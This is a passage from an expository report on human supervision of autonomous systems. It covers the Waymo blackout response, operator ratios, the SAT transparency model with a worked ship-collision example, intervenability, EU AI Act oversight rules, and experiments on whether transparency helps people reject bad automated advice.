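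Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a later filing to the state regulator. Some lights had failed by noon, but its cars had little trouble for several hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its ride service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96 per cent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it in person. The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so not all of these cars were waiting for an agent.

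*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the cars still had to get off the streets.

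Averages would not have predicted this, because the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same reason to call at the same time. The delays may then have produced more calls, since a car waiting at a junction blocks the cars behind it. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system presents each car as a separate problem.

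Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, which partly supports his view. But according to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors at a later hearing that the cars' caution at dark junctions was also part of the problem. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

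An emergency on 8 June 2025 had also served as a warning. Dispatchers had called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that it can react sooner. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This lengthens the cars' neglect time when agents are busiest. It also removes a human check from some crossings, which is an improvement only if the cars handle dark junctions well without it. Human confirmation can also be wrong. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent.

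### Whether the ratio is the right target

Hancock and colleagues argued in 2007 that the number of drones per operator was the wrong question. In their view, the fact that a system can be designed to let one operator control several drones at once doesn't mean it should be. John Senders, another human-factors researcher, replied that handling several machines was useful and practical with good displays, but that the ratio of machines to operators becomes irrelevant if the whole team is treated as a single flexible system.

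Porat and colleagues, who report this exchange, came to a similar view after trying to raise the ratio themselves. They compared one operator controlling three drones with a team of three operators sharing them. The team missed about 1 per cent of the vehicles entering or leaving a building, while the single operator missed 3 per cent despite having better tools. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the task instead of three and a half. With two drones, a second person brought almost no benefit and the pair found the work so calm that it was boring, while four people with four drones talked incessantly.

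Adding people therefore helps only if they have a good way to divide the work. Porat and colleagues found that a single operator does better when the drones' views overlap, and a team does better when they don't. Dividing the work by task can also help. In a test with slow ground vehicles patrolling a fence, participants took nine seconds to identify a hazard when each steered one vehicle while looking for hazards. They took four and a half seconds when they only looked, even though each was watching five vehicles. Only three people took part, and someone or something else still had to steer.

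A team of operators can also share one queue, as Waymo's agents appear to do. If two operators share 22 of the warehouse robots instead of taking 11 each, the same queueing model gives an average wait of 89 seconds instead of 129, because one operator can help a robot while the other is busy. But if all 22 robots get stuck at once, as in a power cut, the last one still waits 10 minutes, as it would with separate queues.

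A company could plan for such surges by setting the longest wait it will accept and calculating how many agents that requires. If all 829 cars in San Francisco had called at once, with each answer taking a minute and no car waiting more than two minutes, each agent could have answered three cars. Waymo would therefore have needed 277 agents for one city, about four times as many as it later reported having on duty worldwide. A company is unlikely to keep that many people on standby for a rare emergency, so it also has to reduce the number of cars that need an answer, by improving what they can do alone or by taking them off the road early.

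San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and to make companies test them in exercises with city agencies. Missy Cummings, who led much of the research on how many drones one person can control, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed a need to regulate remote assistance. A rule that only capped the number of cars per agent could permit the same backlog, though it would be easy to enforce. An exercise in which several hundred cars send requests for help within a few minutes would show how long the last one waits.

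## What a transparent interface shows

When a stranded car requests help, the agent who answers knows little about its situation beyond what her screen shows. Transparency is the degree to which an interface shows what a system is doing, why, what it predicts will happen, and its level of confidence.

Researchers disagree about whether transparency is a quality of the interface or the operator's awareness. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines it as how well an interface helps an operator understand the intent, performance, plans and reasoning of an agent, meaning any software or robot that acts on its own. DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, uses the word for the operator's awareness of what the agent does and intends. We can test whether more transparency makes operators more aware only if it is a quality of the interface,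 because if it means awareness, the claim is true by definition and designers learn nothing from it.

### Explanations, data and controls

Explainability is narrower than transparency, because an explanation gives the reasons for only one output, such as a bank's rejection of a loan application. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, complained that researchers had reduced transparency to explanations of a robot's behaviour. Usage still varies. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, treat "explainable AI" and "automation transparency" as two names for the same thing. But a system could explain every decision on request and still leave its supervisor unaware that it is an hour behind schedule, because she would have to know what to ask.

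Access to raw data does not make a system transparent either. The drone operators Porat and colleagues tested had every reading for each aircraft, but they could check them quickly only after the display marked the faulty ones.

Finally, a person may understand a system without being able to intervene in it. An airline passenger can follow the plane's height, route and arrival time on a seat-back map but cannot change them. Someone on an escalator can press the stop button without knowing anything about the motor. Some researchers cited by Chen and colleagues count control as part of transparency. They call it "directability", which means letting operators change a system's assumptions and guide its problem solving. It is clearer to treat transparency and control separately, because a designer can easily provide one and forget the other.

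### The three levels of the SAT model

Chen and colleagues' Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sets out what an agent's display should show for each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting). Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, its chance of success and its uncertainty.

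To see what this means on a real screen, take an autonomous cargo ship that is heading north at 12 knots. A ferry 5.7 nautical miles away, ahead and to the right, is heading west at the same speed. The ferry is 3.9 miles east of the ship and 4.1 miles north of it. To find out how close they will come, the ship's software uses the ferry's position (*x* miles east, *y* miles north) and its speed relative to the ship (*u* knots east, *w* knots north):

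*time to closest approach = −(xu + yw) ÷ (u² + w²)*

*distance at closest approach = |xw − yu| ÷ √(u² + w²)*

Relative to the ship, the ferry moves 12 knots west and 12 knots south, so *u* and *w* are both −12. The two would be closest after 96 ÷ 288 of an hour, or 20 minutes, at a distance of 2.4 ÷ 17, or 0.14 miles (about 260 metres). The software must keep the ship at least a mile from others, so it proposes to turn 30 degrees to the right, hold that course for 20 minutes and then steer back to its route. The table shows what each level adds to the operator's screen.

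| Level | What it adds to the screen |
|---|---|
| 1: state, goals and plan | The ship's course, speed and destination; the ferry's position and course; the proposed turn, as a dashed line on the chart |
| 2: reasoning and constraints | If neither ship turns, they will pass 0.14 miles apart, and the minimum is 1 mile. The ferry is on the ship's right, so under the collision rules the ship must give way. A left turn would take it across the ferry's bow. Slowing to 8 knots would work but cost 8 minutes. |
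| 3: projected outcomes | With the turn, the ships will pass 1.6 miles apart in 16 minutes, and the ship will arrive 5 minutes late. |
| Uncertainty | The ferry's speed is between 11 and 13 knots, so the ships will pass 1.5 to 1.7 miles apart with the turn, or 0 to 0.4 miles apart without it. Both ranges assume that the ferry holds its course. |

With level 1 alone, the operator can check that the software has detected the ferry, but she has to work out herself whether the turn is necessary. Level 2 lets her compare the software's reasons with what she knows. Suppose she has heard on the radio about a sailing regatta to the ship's right. The list of constraints includes the ferry but no small boats, so she can tell that the software has left them out.

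Endsley's levels build on each other, since an operator cannot understand a fuel reading she has not seen. Chen and colleagues think display levels need not work this way. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (levels 1 and 3). But in the regatta example, the projected gap of 1.6 miles is correct only for the ferry, and an operator who saw nothing else would approve a turn into a crowd of sailing boats. Skipping level 2 is safe when the software has taken everything important into account, but the operator is there partly to check that it has.

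The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is also blurred. The ship's reason for turning is itself a prediction, and Chen and colleagues list a system's past performance under both levels. Designers can still use the model as a checklist, because whether a fact appears on the screen matters more than which level it belongs to.

### Showing uncertainty

The original model places uncertainty at level 3, with the predictions, but a system can also be uncertain about the present. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which extends the model, describes a display for a robot that carries soldiers' supplies. One version drew halos around objects the robot had detected to show how uncertain it was about them.

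Probabilities are hard to read. A rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges and graphics instead of single numbers, though they acknowledge that research on the best format is far from clear.

A range can also mislead if it leaves out an assumption. If the ferry turned 30 degrees to its left just as the ship turned right, the two would pass only 0.14 miles apart. The range of 1.5 to 1.7 miles doesn't include this case because it reflects only uncertainty about the ferry's speed. The screen therefore has to state in words the assumption that the ferry will hold its course, and ideally warn the operator as soon as the ferry begins to turn.

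### Information in both directions

The 2018 extension adds information flowing from the person to the agent. In our example, the operator could mark the regatta on the chart, and the software could then propose slowing to 8 knots, passing 1.2 miles from the ferry and arriving 8 minutes late. She only has to supply a fact the software lacked and doesn't need to steer. The paper also suggested a chat box for such messages, which in 2018 required either a well-trained operator or software that could read ordinary language reliably. Such software is much easier to provide now.

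When the plan changes, its reasons and predictions change too, so the interface has to update all three levels together. If the screen showed the new, slower speed next to the old figure of 1.6 miles, the operator would be judging a plan that no longer existed. The levels are independent only in that a designer may choose to display one without another.

The agent can also show what it has inferred about the people around it. The supply robot's screen includes its estimate of what the soldiers are doing, so they can notice when it is wrong. Holder, Huang and colleagues extend this to each side's capabilities and limits in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*. But correcting the agent's model of the world takes time that a busy operator may not have.

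### What belongs in training

Lyons, who worked for the US Air Force's research office, divides the information differently. He lists four "models" that a robot should convey about itself and its work:

- **Intentional:** why people built it and how it should treat them, including whether it may override an instruction.
- **Task:** its current goal, its progress, its errors and what it can do in these conditions.
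- **Analytical:** the principles by which it reaches decisions.
- **Environment:** the terrain, weather, threats and time limits it has detected.

The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task, and the human-state model covers the operator's workload, stress and fatigue.

Much of this overlaps with SAT, but some of it never changes during a voyage. An officer needs to learn only once that the ship may reject an order that would cause a collision, so a permanent notice would waste space on her screen. Lyons therefore thinks operators can learn much of the intentional and analytical models in training. By the same logic, the display should prioritize whatever has changed since the operator last looked.

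As part of the teamwork model, Lyons wants the robot to show its current level of automation, which our table omits. The table's four rows would look the same whether the ship waited for approval or turned by itself, so the operator could not tell from them what would happen if she did nothing. The screen needs another line, such as "Will not turn without approval" or "Will turn in two minutes unless stopped".

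### Displaying the limits of the work

Ecological interface design starts from the work rather than the agent. Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed it for complex systems such as industrial plants. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) reviews its use. The designer identifies the physical system's limits, then draws them as shapes, sizes and colours so that people can see them without calculating.

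Kilgore and Voshell (2014), in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, applied the approach to teams of unmanned vehicles. Chen and colleagues describe one design in which a larger icon means that a vehicle can reach the target sooner, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can see at a glance why the software passed over the nearest vehicle. Another design draws a vehicle's fuel as a stack of blocks, with a colour for each planned task and a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel, so that a plan that needs too much fuel crosses the line.

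For our ship, an ecological display could shade every heading that would bring it within a mile of the ferry. At 12 knots, the shaded wedge runs from about 23 degrees left of the current course to about 18 degrees right. The dashed line of the proposed turn, at 30 degrees right, lies safely outside. The operator can also see that a turn of 20 degrees would be enough, though the software never proposed one. If the ship holds its course, the wedge widens, and after about eight minutes it reaches the dashed line. From then on the planned turn is too small. (These figures ignore the time the ship takes to swing round, so the real limit would come sooner.)

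This display also gives the operator a partial check on the software. A SAT display presents the planner's own account, so its stated reasons may repeat any mistake the planner has made. If the wedge comes from a separate calculation, a bad plan appears as a dashed line running into the shading. But both displays rely on the same radar, so a ferry the radar missed would produce no wedge. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado likewise had no independent source to consult.

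Cha and colleagues treat ecological design as a way of presenting SAT information rather than an alternative to it. That seems right for the ship, because its operator could use the dashed line and the wedge on the same chart.

### What each arrangement needs

The SAT model does not include separate requirements for a person who approves actions and a person who can only stop them. We have to infer these requirements from the two tasks and then check how well the literature supports them.

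An approver considers one proposal at a time, when the system requests her approval. She needs the case for the proposal, the case against it, and the consequences of refusing. On the ship, the case for turning is the gap of 0.14 miles. The case against is a five-minute delay, the regatta, and the assumption about the ferry's course. If she refuses, the ship holds its course towards the ferry while it searches for another plan. She has about eight minutes before a 30-degree turn is too small, and about 14 minutes before even a 60-degree turn is too small.

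The literature supports showing the approver alternatives. Chen and colleagues include trade-offs between options in level 2, and Cha and colleagues describe a display that shows two plans side by side. The literature gives less support for showing the case against a plan. Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays express outcomes as the chance of success, not of failure, because people thinking about losses tend to gamble to avoid them. This may help someone choose between plans, but an approver has to look for reasons to refuse, and a screen that shows only the chance of success hides them. Showing both figures, and the circumstances in which the plan fails, would serve her better.

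A supervisor on the loop gets no request, so she needs an early sign that the system has departed from its plan, the time left to act, and a control that works. Lyons gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. This is normal if the display shows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but something is wrong if it shows that the robot is returning to base. The hovering looks the same in both cases, so the supervisor can recognise the fault only if the display shows the current step of the plan next to what the robot is doing.

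The literature is weaker on the time left to act. Lyons wants robots to show the time limits they work under, and Zhang and colleagues recommend displaying the time to closest approach. The supervisor's deadline can come sooner than that. On our ship, closest approach is 20 minutes away at the start, but the planned turn is no longer enough after eight minutes. A supervisor who thought she had the full 20 minutes could wait too long for the turn to work. The screen should instead count down to the end of the intervention window.

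Zhang and colleagues also describe remote operators who fit neither role exactly. A "backup" operator watches a ship's data and decides for herself whether to take over, so she needs everything a supervisor needs. A "passive-control" operator stays on standby until the ship requests help, as Waymo's agents do. The request alerts her, but she has not been following events, so it should include a short history of how the problem arose.

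### Intervenability

Suppose the ship should have begun its turn three minutes ago but is still heading north. The supervisor sees it leaving the dashed line. She has five minutes left for the planned turn and nearly eleven for the sharper one. But she can only watch if the one control on her screen sends a new heading to the same faulty steering.

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that the power to review a system is inseparable from the power to intervene in it. He calls a system intervenable if its interface brings together everything a person needs to observe it and change what it does in a particular situation. The system then resumes its normal work, and everyone involved can see that it has.

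Intervention differs from an emergency stop, which shuts the system down and may require an awkward restart. Herrmann's example of intervention involves the automatic brake in lorries. When cars join a motorway close in front of a lorry, the brake may trigger unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the brake for a set time and signal when it came back on. Intervention also differs from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. If drivers press the button at every junction, the manufacturer should probably change the brake's settings.

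Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take. On our ship, the easiest would be to delay the turn until a fishing boat has moved. The operator could also steer past the ferry herself, or raise the minimum distance to 1.5 miles for this encounter only. The more demanding levels involve trying out a change to see its effect, setting a change to take effect later, and adjusting several connected systems without causing trouble in any of them.

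The controls should be as quick to reach as an emergency stop. The interface should show when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control during it. The person should be able to end the intervention quickly and undo its effects. The interface should also keep a record so that people can later judge whether the intervention was right.

These requirements are sensible, but they come from design principles and reasoning, not experiments. Herrmann says that no complete intervention interface exists yet, and that such interfaces are hard to test because people need them only in rare and unexpected situations. Automatic resumption would also create a new danger if the ship went back to its plan while the operator was still steering around the regatta.

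An operator can reverse a change of course but not a collision or a missile launch. The operator has to control an irreversible action before it happens, and the surest way to do that is to have the system wait for consent.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for transparency and intervention in "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions covering its purpose, expected accuracy, human oversight measures, and the known circumstances that could make it unreliable or dangerous. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to collect and interpret its logs. Most of this is background that Lyons would teach in training, and little of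 it describes what the system is doing at a given moment.

The European Commission's *Article 14* is closer to a supervisor's needs. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
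- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This mostly leaves open whether the person is in or on the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exemptions for police, border control and similar uses.

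The article sets no time limits, so a provider could supply a stop button that a typical supervisor would reach too late, and a regulator would have to argue that such oversight was not effective. Making supervisors aware of automation bias may not help much either, since warnings about the car's limits did not prevent the crashes on Victor's test track. What counts as a safe state also depends on the machine, since a ship that stops in the path of a ferry is not safe.

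These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as job screening and biometric identification. It applies them from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

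Even then, Articles 13 and 14, on transparency and oversight, will not apply directly to many of the machines that people supervise. Only a few other articles of the Act apply to the products in Section B of Annex I, which covers cars, aircraft and marine equipment, among others, and to which the new regulation has moved machinery. The requirements of Articles 13 and 14 can still apply to a product through the rules for its sector. In civil aviation, for example, the Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules.

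## Whether transparency improves supervision

Designers and lawmakers who call for transparency assume that people supervise a system better when they can see more of what it is doing and why. Experiments partly support this assumption. People who can see the reasons for a machine's advice usually make better decisions about it, and they seldom take longer or feel more burdened. But most of the gain comes from accepting good advice more often. People often don't get better at rejecting bad advice, which is the main reason for having a supervisor.

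### What the reviews found

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites a 2020 review of experiments by Bhaskara and colleagues and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues for the conclusion that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing their decisions or increasing their perceived workload.

A third review, by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, is part of the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* and covers 17 controlled experiments. Transparency generally improved people's situation awareness and performance without adding to their mental workload, both when they responded to a system's proposals and when they supervised it. The results varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers built the extra information into the main display. Seventeen experiments are also few for a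 conclusion that covers several industries, especially when each research team built its own version of a transparent display.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) is more cautious, calling the experimental evidence "promising but incomplete" because some transparent displays demand more mental effort from operators and nobody has yet properly validated the models behind them. The usual experiment can't validate them because it compares a display showing only level 1 of the SAT model (the system's goals and plan) with one showing all three levels. If operators perform better with the fuller display, we learn that some of the added information helped, but not which part or whether the model divides the information sensibly.

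### Choosing between two plans

Most of the favourable evidence comes from one kind of task. Software recommends one of two plans for a group of unmanned vehicles, and a person accepts the recommendation or picks the other plan. Mercado and colleagues used this task in 2016 to compare three levels of transparency. The software's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions. With more transparency, people made more accurate decisions and rated the software as more trustworthy and easier to use. Their response times and workload did not rise.

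*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a larger experiment with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions. In each mission they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily an outsider could spot each one. The weights of these factors varied by mission, and could be, for example, 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Symbols on a map showed conditions such as rain that would change a vehicle's scores. The software recommended the right vehicle 75 per cent of the time.

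In half the missions, a simple display showed only how much weight the software gave to each factor. In the other half, a detailed display also showed which conditions the software had considered and how it expected them to affect each vehicle. With the detailed display, students made faster, more accurate decisions and reported a lower workload. The detailed display also did some of the students' arithmetic for them, which may help explain why the extra information saved time.

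About half of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. This made no overall difference to their accuracy, speed, workload or trust. But when the software was only somewhat confident, they decided more slowly and rejected more of its advice, both good and bad. A confidence label improves decisions overall only if the advice it marks as doubtful is wrong often enough that rejecting more of it does more good than harm.

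In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots who had to deal with ice on their aircraft with advice from an automated system. Pilots who saw how confident the system was in each case were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many said they rejected any advice that came with low confidence, even though some of it was correct.

There is less evidence from experienced operators, but it is also fairly favourable. For his thesis on ships that avoid collisions by themselves, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they used, developed displays in workshops with five, and tested the displays on 34. The amount of transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. He concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision.

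### Better at accepting advice, no better at rejecting it

A single accuracy figure can hide a problem, because a person who judges advice can make two different mistakes: rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice. Researchers therefore borrow two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Let *H* be the share of good advice that a person accepts and *F* the share of bad advice that she accepts. Then

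*sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)*

*bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]*

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well she tells good advice from bad. Bias measures her general tendency to agree or disagree, and is negative if she leans towards agreeing.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments that used the vehicle task, two of them new. People with detailed displays accepted more good advice, had better sensitivity, decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the software more. But they did not reject more of the bad advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the advice overall.

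The table shows how sensitivity can improve while a person catches fewer errors. It assumes 1,000 recommendations, 800 good and 200 bad. The shares of good advice accepted, 88 and 92 per cent, are the averages from the first of the two new experiments. The shares of bad advice rejected are invented.

| | Simple display | Detailed display, errors caught as before | Detailed display, fewer errors caught |
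|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 704 (88%) | 736 (92%) | 736 (92%) |
| Bad advice rejected | 140 (70%) | 140 (70%) | 130 (65%) |
| Correct decisions | 844 | 876 | 866 |
| Sensitivity | 1.70 | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Bias | −0.33 | −0.44 | −0.51 |
| Bad advice accepted | 60 | 60 | 70 |

With the detailed display (right-hand column), the person makes more correct decisions and has higher sensitivity than with the simple display. She rejects 32 fewer good recommendations but accepts ten more bad ones. The detailed display is therefore better only if accepting a bad recommendation does less than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which may be true for delivery routes but is hardly true for missile launches.

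The first new experiment's results were fairly similar to those in the right-hand column. The students' bias moved from −0.30 with the simple display to −0.48 with the detailed one. They also rejected bad advice slightly less often with the detailed display, though that difference could be due to chance. Their sensitivity did not reliably change.

All six experiments came from the same research programme and used much the same task, so they may share the same peculiarities. The pool also appears to leave out a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues on several unmanned vehicles, because sensitivity improved in all four of the pool's older experiments but worsened in theirs. In their experiment, transparency made people agree with the software more often and reject less of its bad advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also notes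 that some studies found that transparency had no benefit, or that it made decisions less accurate because people became too ready to agree.

One explanation is that people take a detailed display as evidence that somebody has already done the checking. A student who sees three neat bar graphs favouring vehicle A may treat them as a reason to agree instead of comparing them with the map. If so, the display persuades supervisors to accept the software's choice and gives them little help in finding reasons to refuse it.

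### Letting operators choose how much to see

Tatasciore and colleagues thought people might check the software's reasoning more carefully if they had asked to see it. In their first experiment, 73 students completed 150 missions. They saw a simple display in 50 and a detailed one in another 50, in mixed order, and chose between the two in the remaining 50. The software was right 80 per cent of the time.

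Students could find the software's errors by checking the detailed display. If the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph of the software's calculation. The researchers included some missions in which the software made such an error but still recommended the right vehicle, so students couldn't rely on rejecting its advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

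Students who could choose the detailed display asked for it in only 39 per cent of missions, even though it loaded without delay and added little clutter. Twelve of the 73 never asked for it, four always did, and the rest mostly asked when a mission looked hard. The students made no better use of the advice than when the researchers chose the display for them, and they rated their workload higher, perhaps because they had one more decision to make.

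Students did not ask for the detailed display more often in missions marked as high risk, where a wrong choice would cost them more of a cash bonus. This was surprising because in an earlier experiment with the same kind of bonus, people checked the advice more, and rejected more of it when it was wrong, if a mistake would be expensive. The students may have noticed the risk label but not cared enough about losing a few dollars.

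The first experiment was unusual in that students previewed each mission for six seconds before seeing any advice and had to switch between displays from one mission to the next. A second experiment, with 88 other students, removed both features. These students asked for the detailed display in 43 per cent of missions. As in the first experiment, being able to choose did not make students more accurate than they were with either fixed display. They did trust the software more than with the simple display alone, but that is of little benefit if they use it no better.

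These results count against the popular compromise of keeping the screen simple and letting the operator open an explanation when she needs one. That works only if she knows when she needs one, and the errors that matter most may occur in cases that look easy. About a fifth of the students in the two experiments never opened the explanation.

### When more reasoning made people complacent

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether people are less likely to accept bad advice when it comes with reasons. Sixty people each ran a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats and answering a commander's questions. When the convoy approached a possible danger, a program called RoboLeader recommended a detour. It made 18 recommendations over three half-hour missions, and six were wrong. The commander sent messages saying whether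 a danger was real or had passed, so participants had enough information to catch the errors.

One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third saw both, plus the age of the report behind the reason, such as one hour or six hours.

In a second experiment with 60 new participants, the map showed dangers on both the original route and the proposed detour, and RoboLeader's reasons were longer because they covered both routes. The table gives the average number of mistakes per person in each group.

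| | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: dangers shown on the original route only** | | | |
| Bad advice accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Good advice rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| **Experiment 2: dangers shown on both routes** | | | |
| Bad advice accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Good advice rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

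In the first experiment, people who weren't given reasons for the advice accepted more than half of the bad advice. Giving reasons cut that acceptance by about two thirds, which is the strongest evidence here that transparency can help people refuse bad advice. This makes sense because a participant who read that RoboLeader's advice was based on a possible roadside bomb could check whether the commander had just reported the road clear.

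Adding the age of the report undid most of that benefit. Wright and colleagues suggest that it made the situation ambiguous, so people deferred to the software. The problem was probably that nobody had given the participants a rule for using the age. The length of the added text is an unlikely cause, since it was tiny. A four-hour-old report might be stale or still good, and someone who can't tell may assume that RoboLeader has already taken its age into account.

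People who saw both RoboLeader's reasons and the age of the report were better at noticing objects and people around the convoy than those who saw only the reasons. They also rated RoboLeader as more trustworthy, even though they accepted more than twice as much of its bad advice. A designer who measured only trust and awareness of the surroundings would have picked the worse display.

In the second experiment, the reasons made no reliable difference. People who saw only the recommendation accepted just one piece of bad advice in six, which left little room for improvement. But participants in this experiment rejected between three and four pieces of good advice each, compared with about one in the first. They made about 13 correct decisions out of 18 whatever RoboLeader displayed, while the group with reasons in the first experiment made nearly 16. The fuller map seems to have made people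 more sceptical of advice in general without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. Comparisons between the two experiments are less reliable than those within each, because the researchers recruited the two sets of participants separately.

### The US Army's aviators

The most direct challenge to transparency is a US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that pilots do better when the display hides how the automation makes its decisions. In the study, 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours used a desktop program that imitates cockpit work. Each had to do four tasks at once: respond to warning lights, retune radios on instruction, keep a moving circle on a target with a joystick, and balance the fuel in two tanks.

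Automation could take over any of these tasks, but performed them only about as well as a novice or slightly better. A computer model estimated the aviator's workload from what was happening on the screen. The system picked a task to automate when the estimate rose too high, and one to return to the aviator when it fell too low.

The researchers varied the display and the method of handover (the transfer of a task between person and system). The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act, and let the aviator adjust some of the system's rules. The opaque display showed only a switch for each task. In voluntary handovers, a switch changed colour to suggest a transfer, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handovers, the system made the transfer itself, and the aviator could not refuse or reverse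 it. Everyone worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations.

Vogl and colleagues report that the transparent display raised workload (*p* = .002) and that the opaque one gave better comprehension and projection, the two higher levels of situation awareness (*p* = .005). These low *p*-values mean that differences at least this large would be unlikely if the display had no effect. But each comes from a test on a combined set of ten measures, which can show that the displays had different effects but not which display was better. The separate measures are needed for that, and the table gives the averages for several of them.

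| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

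Comprehension was indeed better with the opaque display. Projection was much better with the *transparent* one, which is the opposite of what Vogl and colleagues say in their summary. (In their conclusion, they also write that transparency supported projection.)

The workload result has the same problem. Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed reliably between the displays. The researchers put a minus sign in front of both so that a higher number would always mean more workload. The table shows the scores without the minus signs, and aviators did better on both measures with the transparent display. Their ratings of their own workload hardly differed between the displays (*p* = .765).

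The report's text and its table of averages contradict each other, so one of them must be wrong. If the table is right, the transparent display improved every measure that differed reliably between the displays, except comprehension. Otherwise, some of the table's numbers have the wrong labels or signs. Until the researchers correct the error, the study is weak evidence against transparency and a poor basis for their advice to make opaque displays the default in Army aircraft.

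The handover results don't have this contradiction. Comprehension was clearly better when handovers were voluntary (*p* < .001), and so was performance on the radio task, though perception was slightly worse. The improvement in comprehension is partly a matter of memory, because one of the questions asked which tasks the system had automated in the previous round, and an aviator who had flipped the switches herself would find that easier to answer.

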